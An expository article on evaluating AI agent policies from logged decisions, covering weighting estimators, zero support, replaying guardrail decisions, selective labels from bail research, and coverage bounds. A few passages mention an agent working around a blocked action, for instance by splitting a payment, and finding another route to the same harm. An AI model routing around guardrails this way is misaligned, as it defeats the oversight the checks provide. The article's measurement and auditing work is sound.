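Replay works mainly because the logging policy chooses actions uniformly at random. If the policy favors some actions, the software has to discard additional rows at random to correct the imbalance. If the policy never takes an action in some situation, the log has no row for scoring that action there.

### "Approve everything", scored three ways

A third estimator, self-normalized weighting, works like the first but divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows. With full support, the weights average about 1, so the two estimates are close in a large log, but the self-normalized one is usually less noisy. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this estimator as asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its bias disappears as the log grows.

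For the policy that approves every request, each of the 720 approved small claims has a weight of 1 / 0.9, and every other row has a weight of 0.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Treatment of the 200 large claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | (648 / 0.9) / 1,000 | 0.72 | Count as 0 |
| Self-normalized weighting | (648 / 0.9) / (720 / 0.9) | 0.90 | Drop out |
| Matching | 648 / 720 | 0.90 | Drop out |

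The current policy scores 0.904. An analyst using the first method would reject the change, while one using either of the others would probably recommend it, because it would save the cost of human review with almost no loss. Both would have applied a standard formula to the same log. The first answer is correct if the agent gets every large claim wrong, and the second is correct if it does as well on large claims as on small ones, but we cannot tell from the log whether either is true.

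None of the three calculations reveals the problem. The usual 95% confidence interval around the first estimate runs from about 0.69 to 0.75, and with a million requests it would shrink to between 0.719 and 0.721. If the agent handles large claims perfectly, the true value is 0.92, so the extra data would only make a wrong answer look more certain. Douglas and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the log covers only actions that the target policy would never take and the estimate is exactly 0 with no variance.

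The first method's estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Suppose the company had marked errors as 1 and correct refunds as 0. Of the 720 approved claims, 72 went wrong, so the estimated error rate is (72 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.08. That implies 92% of refunds would be correct, compared with 72% under the original labels. The estimates differ because the method counts the large claims as 0 in both cases, and 0 now means a correct refund instead of an error. The other two methods give 90% with either set of labels.

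Dropping the unsupported claims also distorts comparisons between policies. Under self-normalized weighting, sending everything to a human still scores 0.94. A policy that sends small claims to a human but approves large ones scores 0.95, because only the 80 small claims that went to a human count towards it, and 76 of those were correct. Approving large claims raises the estimate only because the 200 large claims, which had a lower success rate of 0.90, drop out. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that a program searching for the policy with the highest self-normalized estimate is rewarded for moving towards actions that the log doesn't cover.

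The two weighting methods can give different estimates even when no probability is exactly zero. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) evaluated the last version of a teaching system that had changed a lot over time. Plain weighting underestimated its value, and self-normalized weighting overestimated it. The early versions had assigned much easier items, which the last version would seldom choose, so the rows they logged had small weights. Plain weighting still counted those rows in full when it divided by the number of rows, whereas they barely affected the self-normalized estimate.

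Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, for logs with this defect, the error of plain weighting equals, on average, the reward that the target policy would earn on its unsupported actions. They also show that the gap can be detected, because the mean weight and the share of the target policy's decisions that fall on unsupported actions add up to 1 on average. In the refund log the weights sum to 800 over 1,000 rows, so the mean is 0.8 and the missing share is 0.2. Anyone with correct propensities can run this simple check, although in a small log the mean will also vary by chance.

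They also studied programs that use such a log to search for a good policy. In one of their examples, outcomes range from −1 to 0, so counting an unsupported action as 0 gives it the best possible score. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but if the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, the search may return it even with unlimited data.

Sachdeva and colleagues turned two datasets into logs of decisions. One was CIFAR10, a collection of small labeled pictures, where the action was to guess a label. They removed support by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero, and made the logging policy increasingly deterministic until about 80% of actions had no support. As that share rose, the policies learned with plain weighting got worse. On the other dataset, which came from credit-card fraud, they also shifted the outcomes from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0,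 which did much more damage. Adding more data eventually stopped helping. These experiments tested learning rather than the evaluation of one fixed policy, but the learned policies were poor because the estimates used to choose them were wrong.

### How agents come to have zero support

Full support is easy to arrange when a website picks one of 20 articles, but much harder with agents. The most obvious obstacle is a fixed rule, like the one that sends every large refund claim to a human. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a bot that started with a deterministic, rule-based policy. The developers had to add random exploration to get logs they could use to evaluate other policies.

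At temperature 0, every token except the most probable one has, in principle, a propensity of 0. At a higher temperature, some tokens may still have no chance of being chosen. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists several common settings that remove improbable tokens before the model draws one. For example, a setting called top-p, when set to 0.9, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the token that begins "approve" has probability 0.08 and the one that begins "escalate" has 0.92, top-p removes the first and the model always escalates.

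Servers can add considerable randomness even at temperature 0. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, restarted coding agents partway through a task at temperature 0 with nothing changed. For one model, at least 90% of the continuations differed from the original run, and for another about half did. This accidental variation can produce a few rows for other actions, but it comes from the serving software and nobody knows the propensities.

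Blocked tools have no support by design. A model normally gives every option at least a tiny probability, but masking an action reduces its probability to exactly 0. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the formula. Blocking also changes the propensities of the remaining actions. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested a method that blocks forbidden actions at each step and scales up the probabilities of the others to make up the difference. This changed the probability of one complete run by a factor of 46.7 compared with the original model restricted to permitted runs. Weighting such a log therefore requires the propensities after blocking.

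A tool that the company adds next month will have no support in this month's log, however randomly the agent chose its actions. The same is true of an option that the agent gains only from a new line in its prompt.

Even when no action is explicitly blocked, an agent that writes its own commands has endless possible actions. Gonuguntla notes that the logging policy will give almost no probability to most of what a different model would do. In the experiments, when one model replaced another early in a run, the first action afterwards differed from the recorded one about three quarters of the time.

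When a run has several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at each decision, so a single unsupported action prevents us from scoring the whole run. The agent may also reach situations that don't appear in the log. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves a related result about systems that learn from data they collect themselves. Suppose we change how much such a system learned from one observation and want to know how it would have turned out. We can replay the recorded data through the changed system, but that system would have collected different data afterward. In general, replay cannot recover the true effect of the change, even if we could replay every possible continuation and knew how likely each one originally was. In one of the paper's examples, the replayed effect and the true effect have opposite signs. We can recover the true effect when the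 system influences its future data only through actions with known propensities, and those actions have support.

### Could a language model grade the alternative?

A language model could read the 200 large claims and the agent's handling of the small ones, then grade each approval by predicting whether it would have ended well. Its predictions may be good, because its training covers much that isn't in the log, such as how refund calculators tend to fail. But the two worlds have the same log, so the model would give the same grades in both. If those grades favor one world over the other, the reason is the model's training or prompt, because no recorded outcome distinguishes the two.

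*Causal Judge Evaluation* keeps an automated judge's scores separate from real outcomes. Every row has a score, but only some have the real outcome, and a separate entry shows which ones do. All of the rows describe actions that the logging policy took, so even if every row had its real outcome, we could check the judge only on actions of that kind. The judge might agree with 95% of the marks on approved small claims and still miss a fault that affects large amounts.

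The same problem arises when people explain failures by reading transcripts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that labeling a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. It cites an earlier catalog of 14 failure types, based on 150 transcripts, in which poor verification was also frequent in successful runs. Someone who reads only a failed run might easily blame the poor verification.

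The refund company can still use a model's grades, as long as it reports them as predictions. If the model predicts that 85% of approved large claims will come out right, the estimate for approving everything is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.89. Of this, 0.72 comes from recorded outcomes and 0.17 from the model's predictions. To test those predictions, the company would have to approve some large claims, perhaps in a test copy of the system, and record what happens.

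## Can a stricter or looser rule be tested on old decisions?

Companies that plan to change an approval rule or a guardrail (an automatic check that can block an agent's action) often replay old decisions to see which ones the change would have affected. They can often find out by re-judging those decisions under the new rule and listing the verdicts that change. This list is called a decision diff, and producing it is a more modest goal than predicting a new policy's score.

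A team can make a similar list when it changes the model instead of the rule. The practitioner's blog tianpan.co (2026) describes running a new model on historical cases and listing the denied cases that the new model would have approved, without acting on any of them. According to the blog, compliance teams want such a list when somebody finds a serious bug in the old model.

Neither list shows what would have happened after the changed verdicts. Product descriptions sometimes fail to separate changed verdicts from their consequences. Nomotic's *Counterfactual Behavioral Replay* counts how many more denials a new set of rules would have produced over the last 30 days, but Nomotic also promises "projected outcomes" in the documentation. The count can be calculated from good records, but the outcomes can only be predicted, because the agent never worked under the new rules.

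### Moving the refund limit

Suppose a fixed rule at the refund company sends large claims, those for more than $200, to a human, and the agent decides the rest. The company is considering lowering the limit to $100. If 150 of the 720 approved claims were for more than $100, those 150 would go to a human instead. The other 280 claims already went to a human, so exactly 150 verdicts would change.

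To get this number, the company needs the amount of each claim. A log that only labels claims "small" or "large" does not show which of the 720 were above $100. The company also needs to know which rule was in force for each decision. If the limit was $50 for one busy weekend, an $80 claim would have gone to a human. The proposed $100 limit would be looser for that claim, although it is stricter for most of the log.

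Suppose the company wants to raise the limit to $500, and 120 of the 200 large claims are for $500 or less. The agent could then decide those 120 itself. It sends a random 10% of small claims to a human, and if it did the same here, it would approve about 108. We can't list which 108, because the agent never made a choice about any of the 120. It might also be more careful with a $400 claim than with a $40 one, so the number could be anything from 0 to 120.

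The count would be more reliable if the log had recorded the agent's proposed decision on every large claim before the rule overruled it. If the agent had proposed approving 95 of the 120, the new limit would let those 95 through, provided the agent still made the same proposals. But the log would still have no outcomes for those 95, and by the two-worlds argument, no calculation on the log can supply them.

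Many logs do not keep refused proposals. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), a draft proposal for a record format, observes that audit systems commonly record the actions an agent performed, so a denial leaves no record. It proposes recording the authorization decision instead, which exists whether or not an action follows. This helps only if the agent requests authorization, and an agent prompted not to approve claims above $200 may never propose approving one, so there will be no denial to record.

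### Four classes of replay

*Reckon*, a small open-source project for recording agents' decisions, sorts questions of this kind into four classes. The second and third classes each require everything the previous class requires, plus something more.

| Class | What one wants to know | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| C0, identity | Does replay reproduce what happened? | How the program ran and what made it deterministic |
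| C1, tightening | Which actions would a stricter rule have blocked? | The form of the comparison, the value compared and the policy value in force |
| C2, loosening | Which further actions would a looser rule have allowed? | The rejected candidates and their values |
| C3, state-coupled | What follows once a changed decision alters later states? | No record is enough |

In the project's example, an agent requests a transfer of 4,200 under a rule that the amount must be less than 5,000. The record contains both numbers, the "less than" comparison and the source of the limit, so anyone can work out that a limit of 4,000 would have blocked the transfer. It also lists the two candidates, "transfer" and "hold", and includes the developer's declaration that there were no others, so the record is enough for C2.

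Reckon's software assumes that a record covers only the action taken unless the developer has declared the list of candidates complete. If the source of a policy value is unknown, the record can't rise above C0. These defaults seem right for a gate that chooses between "transfer" and "hold". But an agent that writes its own shell commands has no complete list of candidates for anyone to declare, so most of its decisions can't correctly be rated C2.

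The project also reports testing five systems, all of which produced records that looked sufficient but were not. Two were live trading agents, and the repository contains the materials for the other three.

One of the three was Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that checks requests against written rules. Reckon's documentation describes two decisions with the same input, rule version and OPA version but opposite results, and nothing in the record explained the difference. Such a difference can arise when a rule reads a setting that changes while the rule's text stays the same. The record then needs to include the value the rule used as well as the rule's version number.

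A simple check for this problem is to re-judge the old decisions under the old rule before trying a new one. In the OPA case, the two decisions have identical inputs, so the old rule would give both the same verdict, and one of those verdicts would contradict the record. The check would not recover the missing setting, but it would show the team that a comparison with the new rule can't be trusted. It might miss the problem if the log held only one of the two decisions.

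In the test of LangGraph, three runs stored the same written reason for a decision but had two different outcomes. The threshold that separated the outcomes appeared nowhere in the 12,286 bytes the runs saved. This is consistent with an explanation by the user pawel-twardziak in *What is the equivalent of a transaction log for agent systems?*, a thread on LangChain's forum. A LangGraph checkpoint holds the state that results from a step, but not the assembled prompt, the model's settings or any other tool calls the model considered. Developers can look for those in a separate trace, but it may be incomplete because the tracing software can sample events or drop them under load. LangGraph lets developers choose what goes into the state, so they could have saved the threshold there.

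Temporal is a harder case for Reckon's argument because replay is central to the product. Temporal recovers interrupted programs by running their code again against a recorded history. In Reckon's test, the history contained a decision to trade, but rerunning the code produced a decision to skip the trade. According to the project, Temporal caught the mismatch when the decision scheduled an activity, but not when it only changed the program's return value. If that is right, a replay that finishes without an error does not prove that every decision matched the original. The three tests show that such gaps can occur in well-known tools, but not how often they do.

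### When the rule is a language model

A fixed comparison gives the same result every time, but many guardrails use a language model to decide whether an action is allowed. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two such guardrails on banking decisions. One was a general language model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, and the other was a specialized model that outputs "allow", "review" or "block", with a probability for each.

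Khatchadourian constructed 108 situations with known correct verdicts and gave each one to both models three times. On average, 93.1% of the general model's verdicts matched its most common verdict in the same situation, which probably means that its verdict varied in about a fifth of the situations. The specialized model was more consistent, at 98.7%, but less accurate, giving the correct verdict 54.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the general model.

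If a company replaced one such guardrail with another and re-judged last month's decisions, some verdicts would change by chance. Re-judging the same decisions several times with the old guardrail would show roughly how many.

Models may also give a verdict when the record lacks the fact the rule depends on. In one of Khatchadourian's tasks, whether a bank's referral offer had expired depended on the date, so the correct verdict without a date was "review". The specialized model allowed all 40 requests that had no date. The general model allowed 20, sent three to review and gave no usable answer to the other 17. A program comparing two dates would normally stop with an error if one were missing, but the specialized model's list of verdicts would look complete.

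### After the first changed verdict

A stricter rule can be safely tested on old records when the decisions are separate, like refund claims from unrelated customers. The rule only removes actions, so the log already holds all the actions that remain. This doesn't work when one decision affects the next.

Suppose a simpler refund agent approves any claim up to $200, as long as the day's approved claims total no more than $300. Three claims arrive in the order shown below, and the company wants to test a lower limit of $160 per claim.

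| Claim | Old rule | New rule, using the recorded daily total | New rule, with the daily total recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | Approve | Human | Human |
| $150 | Human | Human | Approve |
| $120 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

Under the old rule, approving the $180 claim used up so much of the daily total that the $150 claim had to go to a human. The new rule sends the $180 claim to a human, which leaves room to approve the $150 one. The stricter limit therefore leads to an approval that the old rule prevented, and you would miss it by re-judging each record separately.

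The correction is easy here because the daily total is simple arithmetic. According to Reckon's documentation, no one can certify an answer to any question about altered later states, which seems slightly too strong for cases like this. We have to assume that the same customers would have sent the same claims in the same order. That is plausible over a day, but less so over a month in which customers learn that the company has become stricter.

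The calculation is no longer possible when later states depend on what the agent does. An agent usually keeps working after a guardrail blocks its action. It might ask the customer for a receipt, try a different tool, split one payment into two smaller ones, or give up. If the original action was allowed, the log doesn't show which of these the agent would have done. Re-judging a run can find the first verdict that the stricter rule would change, but the steps recorded after that point come from a run in which the action went ahead.

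A total of "additional denials over the last 30 days" can therefore be too high or too low. It is too high if the agent would have changed its approach after the first denial, and too low if it would have kept trying the blocked action. The number of runs with at least one changed verdict is more reliable, provided the runs do not affect one another.

Khatchadourian's main banking experiment shows how much can depend on what the agent does next. An agent attempted 90 simulated customer-service tasks, three times each, under three set-ups. In the simplest, software carried out any proposed action that passed basic checks, such as whether its arguments were valid. The other two kept those checks and each added one of the guardrails for actions that would change something in the bank's systems. After a refusal, the agent got a generic message and could make up to two more proposals. A third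 refusal ended the run.

| Set-up | Runs | Successes | Unknown outcomes | Runs ended by a third refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 270 | 121 | 10 | None reported |
| With the general language model | 270 | 81 | 7 | 71 |
| With the specialized model | 270 | 70 | 7 | 108 |

Of the two set-ups with a guardrail, one had a third fewer successes than the simplest set-up and the other had 42% fewer. The three set-ups would rank in the same order whatever the unknown outcomes were. Someone with only the log from the simplest set-up could have re-judged its actions and listed those that each guardrail would refuse. They could not have worked out the 81 or 70 successes from that list, because both counts depend on how the agent responded to the refusals. Khatchadourian notes that some of the refusals may have been useful, so fewer successes don't necessarily mean that the guardrails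 made things worse.

The stricter systems' logs leave a similar gap. Khatchadourian examined how the runs with three refusals ended and found that many of the refusals had nothing to do with the guardrails' judgment. The software refused any proposal accompanied by more than 90,000 bytes of information, without showing the proposal to the model. This size limit accounted for every refusal in 67 of the 71 runs with the general model and 57 of the 108 with the specialized one.

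Khatchadourian says that the audit cannot show which of these runs would have succeeded with a larger size limit or a different recovery policy, meaning a different rule for what the agent may do after a refusal. The logs record the proposals that the software refused, but not what either model would have decided about the oversized ones or how the rest of the task would have gone. Khatchadourian concludes that measuring the effect of either change would take another experiment.

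### Bail and loans

Researchers who study courts have long had the same difficulty. They can find out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such data selectively labeled because the decision-makers' choices determine which outcomes anyone observes. Lenders, too, learn whether a customer repays only if they make the loan.

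Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction for comparing an algorithm with human judges. It needs judges who release different shares of defendants, and a court that assigns cases to them roughly at random. The analyst starts with the most lenient judge, whose decisions reveal the most outcomes. The algorithm predicts the risk of each defendant this judge released, and the analyst removes the riskiest until the share released matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's.

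For example, suppose the most lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 100 fail to return. To test a release rate of 80%, we remove the 100 released defendants whom the algorithm considers riskiest. If 40 of them had failed to return, 60 failures remain, or 6% of the 1,000 defendants. If a stricter judge also releases 80%, and 8% of all the defendants that judge sees fail to return, the algorithm has chosen better whom to detain.

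Random assignment makes the two judges' defendants comparable. A judge may notice things in the courtroom that never reach the file, which would bias a simple comparison between released and detained defendants. Contraction compares everyone assigned to one judge with everyone assigned to another, so it can work even when the judges use information the algorithm lacks.

Contraction can't test a release rate above the most lenient judge's, which is 90% in the example. Even below that rate, it never lets the algorithm release someone whom that judge detained, so it tests the algorithm as an extra filter on the judge's decisions. The result describes the algorithm acting alone only to the extent that the algorithm and the judge agree about whom to detain. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic and uses the assignment of cases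 in a more formal statistical analysis.

Researchers have to assume more to learn about cases outside the released group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes assuming that when several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case, accepting it would have ended badly. This may be reasonable when experienced people reach the same conclusion separately. It would make little sense for the refund log, because a fixed rule sent all 200 large claims to a human and nobody judged whether the agent could handle them.

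Contraction works for stricter bail rules partly because a jailed defendant can't choose to skip a court date, so the result of detention is known on that measure. Blocking an agent's action has no such known result, because the agent goes on to do something else. A company could randomly assign requests to several guardrails of different strictness and apply contraction to the most lenient one. This would show which harmful actions a stricter guardrail would have caught when the agent first tried them, but not whether the agent would have found another way to do the same harm or would still have finished the task.

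Even for bail, the result of detention is known only if we leave out its effects on the defendant's life. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that many arguments about cash bail concern these effects, such as whether it "punishes the poor". Also, when a judge sets a bail amount, the defendant may or may not pay it, so old court records alone can't show how many more people a higher amount would have kept in jail.

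## How does branch coverage limit what a log can show?

The refund log has no outcome for an approved large claim, but large claims are only a fifth of the requests, so their outcomes can move the new policy's score by at most a fifth of the scale. We can therefore still use an incomplete log to find a range for the score. We work out what share of the new policy's decisions the log covers, then calculate the score with the best possible outcomes for the rest and again with the worst.

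### Defining branch coverage

Branch coverage is the share of a target policy's decisions for which the log holds outcomes of the same action in the same kind of situation. Write d(x, a) for the share of the target policy's decisions that consist of taking action a in situation x, and N(x, a) for the number of logged decisions of that kind with a recorded outcome. Then

C = Σₓ Σₐ d(x, a) × 1[N(x, a) ≥ 1]

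where the last factor is 1 if the log has at least one such row and 0 if it has none. When each run contains a single decision, d(x, a) is just p(x) × π(a | x).

For the policy that approves every refund claim, C = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. For the policy that sends every claim to a human, C = 1. The log is the same in both cases, so coverage depends on both the log and the target policy. Both values differ from the share of filled rows in the table, which is 75% because the log has outcomes for three of the four combinations of claim size and action.

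The symbol u stands for the share of the target policy's decisions with zero support. In the refund example, u is 0.2, which equals 1 − C. In other logs, 1 − C can be larger than u, because an action with a small propensity has support but may be missing from the log by chance.

In software testing, "branch coverage" has a different meaning. It is the share of branches that the tests cause a program to take, where a branch is one of the two ways the program can go at a condition. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, studied eleven Java projects with 51,382 such branches. They forced conditions to go the other way and reran the tests that reached them. For 18% of the covered branches, no test failed after the change, though in a sample of 22 of these changes, about a third were harmless because they left the program's results the same. An agent's log can have a similar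 weakness if it records an action but has no reliable mark for how it turned out. The definition above therefore counts only rows with an outcome, and those outcomes are only as reliable as the grader that produced them.

### The worst-case interval

To find the limits on a target policy's value, we split it into two parts, as Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, do:

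V(π) = S + M

S is the contribution of decisions whose actions have support, which we can estimate by reweighting the log. M is the contribution of the others. If every outcome lies between 0 and 1, M lies between 0 and u, so

S ≤ V(π) ≤ S + u

Such limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. For the policy that approves everything, S is 0.72 and the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.92. The two worlds described earlier, in which the agent gets every large claim right or every one wrong, give the two ends of the interval. Any narrower interval would exclude a possibility that the log allows, so it would need a further assumption about large claims.

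Unlike the plain weighted estimate, the interval does not depend on which outcome is marked as 1. Marking errors as 1 gives an error rate between 0.08 and 0.28, which is the same interval.

The current policy scores 0.904, which is inside the interval, so we can't rank the two policies from this log. The ranking depends on q, the share of large claims the agent would handle correctly. Approving everything scores 0.72 + 0.2q, which reaches 0.904 when q is 0.92. The agent would therefore have to do slightly better than the human reviewers, who get 90% of those claims right. The new policy could beat the current one by at most 0.016 but could fall short by as much as 0.184. We can't tell from these bounds which result is more likely, and the score leaves out the money saved on reviewers.

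So far the calculation treats the log's averages as exact. With 1,000 requests, the lower end has a 95% margin of about 0.03 and the upper end about 0.02, so a cautious interval runs from 0.69 to 0.94. Khan and colleagues point to standard methods for calculating these margins more carefully. With a million requests the margins would nearly vanish, but the interval would still be about 0.2 wide because of the missing branch.

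### When we can rank two policies

Two policies can be comparable even when their intervals overlap. For example, a policy that sends small claims to a human and approves large ones has an interval from 0.76 to 0.96, which overlaps with the interval for approving everything. But both policies approve every large claim, so those claims add the same amount to both scores. The policies differ only on small claims, where the log has outcomes for both actions, and the estimated difference is 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.04.

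Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, states the general condition. With randomized logging and a complete record of each situation, the log determines the difference between two policies exactly if they choose every unsupported action with the same probability in the same situations. Otherwise the difference has a range of possible values, whose width is

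W = (h − ℓ) × Σₓ p(x) Σₐ |π₁(a | x) − π₂(a | x)|

Here the outcomes lie between ℓ and h, and the inner sum includes only unsupported actions. The width therefore measures how often the policies disagree about untried actions. Apart from sampling error, a comparison is settled when the lowest and highest possible differences have the same sign.

| First policy | Second policy | Lowest difference | Highest difference | Settled? |
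|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Current policy | −0.184 | +0.016 | No |
| Approve everything | Send everything to a human | −0.22 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Approve everything | Send small claims to a human, approve large ones | −0.04 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Approve small claims, send large ones to a human | Current policy | −0.004 | −0.004 | Yes |

The second row shows that a ranking is sometimes possible despite a gap in the log. Even if the agent made no mistakes on large claims, human review of every claim would still beat approving everything, because the agent's worse performance on small claims would outweigh that advantage.

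With only 1,000 requests, sampling error could account for the differences in the last three rows. Only 80 small claims in the log went to a human, so the 95% margin on the −0.02 in the second row is about 0.04. The margins in the last two rows are also slightly larger than the differences. If the success rates stayed the same, a log of 10,000 requests would settle these three rows, but no number of requests would settle the first.

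Li tested the condition on 1,930 questions from a public benchmark that asks a system to pick the right software tool or decline to pick one. The benchmark has the correct answer for every question, but Li revealed the outcome of only one randomly chosen action per question, as a real log would. In five runs, some tools also had no chance of being chosen. A learned policy and a simple word-matching policy disagreed on some of those tools, so the log could not determine the exact difference between the policies in any of the five runs. Making the learned policy decline whenever it would have chosen one of those tools increased the average width of the range of possible differences from 0.13 to 0.21, because the word-matching policy still chose them and the change created new disagreements.

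A different repair worked in all five runs. Where the policies disagreed and either choice lacked support, the new policy kept the old policy's choice. In the refund example, this means approving small claims and leaving large ones with the human reviewers, as in the last row of the table. The repair gives up any improvement that depends on an untried action and keeps any mistakes the old policy makes in those cases. Li also found that sampling error was still too large to establish an improvement in any of the 15 runs on the benchmark, whose test sets held between 57 and 132 questions.

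### When the log has a few rows

If the refund agent had approved each of the 200 large claims with 1% probability, the log would contain two such approvals on average. There is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that it would contain none, and branch coverage would then still be 0.8 even though the action had support.

If the log does contain two approved large claims, each has a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100, so the two results represent 200 claims. The estimate for approving everything is 0.72 if both approvals were wrong, 0.82 if one was right and 0.92 if both were right, which are the bottom, middle and top of the worst-case interval. Two correct approvals would not be strong evidence of a high success rate, since an agent that gets half of large claims wrong would still get two right a quarter of the time. To estimate a success rate near 0.9 to within 0.05, we would need about 140 approved large claims,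 or roughly 70,000 requests at this rate of exploration.

A common check for this problem is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each row. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* interprets it as the number of examples with full information that the log is worth. If all 1,000 rows have the same weight, nₑ is 1,000. If a few rows have most of the weight, it is much smaller.

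The effective sample size, nₑ, is calculated only from the rows in the log, so it can be badly misleading when the log has no rows for a branch. For a policy of approving everything, the original log has 720 rows of equal weight, so nₑ is 720. Adding two approved large claims reduces nₑ to 48, even though the log now contains evidence about a branch it previously missed.

A measure from Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, does register it. They compare the target policy's share of decisions on each pair, d(x, a), with that pair's share of the data, q(x, a):

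Ψ = Σₓ Σₐ d(x, a)² / q(x, a)

Ψ is 1 when the two sets of shares match, and it grows without limit as data become scarcer for an action the target policy takes. The average squared error of a weighted estimate is provably at most proportional to Ψ / n.

| Target policy | Log | Branch coverage | Effective sample size | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything to a human | Original | 1 | 122 | 8.2 |
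| Approve everything | Original | 0.8 | 720 | Infinite |
| Approve everything | Two large claims approved | 1 | 48 | 20.9 |

Where support is complete, the effective sample size is 1,000 / Ψ. In the middle row this formula gives 0, a much better warning than 720. Branch coverage has the opposite weakness. In the last row it is already 1, even though all we know about a fifth of the requests comes from two of them. A log is therefore easier to judge with both the branch coverage and the number of rows behind that coverage.

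### Coverage of whole runs

Most agents make many decisions before anyone knows how a run turned out. Suppose a run has ten decisions, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being covered. The chance that all ten are covered is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If a single uncovered decision leaves the final outcome unknown, the worst-case interval for the policy's value is 0.89 wide.

| Coverage of each decision | Runs of 5 fully covered | Runs of 10 fully covered | Runs of 30 fully covered |
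|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

Real decisions are rarely independent. If all the uncovered decisions fall in the same fifth of the runs, 80% of runs are fully covered, but if they are spread out, every run may contain at least one. Coverage is also hard to calculate, because we don't know what the agent would see after an action that the log doesn't contain, so we can't say how often the target policy would meet each later situation.

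Long runs make estimates less reliable even when every action has support, because the weights multiply at each step. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an example with two possible actions and a situation that never changes. The logging policy chooses by a fair coin toss, while the target policy always takes the same action. Over ten steps, only one run in 1,024 on average matches the target policy throughout, and it gets a weight of 1,024. In general, if the target policy is at most c times as likely as the logging policy to take any action, a run of H steps can have a weight of up to cᴴ. With c at 1.1, the maximum weight is about 2.6 after 10 steps and 117 after 50. So weighting whole runs works well only for target policies that stay very close to the logging policy.

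If the log in the coin-toss example records an outcome for each action, 1,000 runs of ten steps contain about 5,000 examples of the action the target policy would take, all in the same situation. That should make the policy easy to evaluate, but weighting whole runs wastes nearly all of those examples. Jiang and Xie explain that methods that evaluate single steps can avoid this waste if the current situation contains everything relevant from the past. The log then needs to cover the situations and actions the target policy would meet, whatever route led to them.

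A language-model agent's situation includes everything in its context, so two runs that differ at the first step usually won't reach an identical situation again. To pool their later steps, an analyst has to describe each situation by a few details, such as the last tool called and the amount of money involved, and assume the rest don't matter.

### What counts as the same situation

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, measured how much this choice matters in a public log of a multinational company's purchasing. The log has 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, such as creating an order or recording an invoice. They treated the next event in a case as the action, with 42 possible kinds. They described situations at three levels of detail and calculated the blind mass, the share of logged decisions whose situation-action pair had fewer than a set number of examples.

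| Description of the situation | Situations | Situation-action pairs | Blind mass, fewer than 200 examples | Blind mass, fewer than 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest event | 42 | 498 | 0.0077 | 0.0324 |
| Also item type and whether the invoice needs a goods receipt | 190 | 1,217 | 0.0194 | 0.0681 |
| Also value band and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 3,262 | 0.0462 | 0.1253 |

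The events are the same in every row, but adding four facts to the description of each case nearly quadrupled the blind mass at the threshold of 1,000. That threshold is demanding, since 1,000 examples are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 0.03. At a threshold of 50, the blind mass under the most detailed description was only 0.0165.

Pal and Bhattacharya weight each pair by how often it occurs in the log, so a pair that never occurs has a weight of 0, and these figures don't measure what an untried action would do. In the refund log, with a threshold of 100, their formula gives a blind mass of 0.08, all from the 80 small claims that went to a human. Approving a large claim adds nothing because it never happens in the log. If we instead use the weights of the policy that approves everything, the blind mass at the same threshold is 0.2. Anyone assessing a new policy needs the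 second calculation, because the first can be low even if the new policy would act completely differently from the logged one.

Pal and Bhattacharya also looked at whole cases. They defined a gate that lets an agent act alone in a situation only if the log has at least 50 examples of it, the next action is predictable enough, and the sums of money are not too large. They measured predictability by entropy, which is 2 bits when four next actions are equally likely. With an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps passed, but only 49.6% of cases passed at every step. With a limit of 1.5 bits, 53.3% of steps and 7.1% of cases passed.

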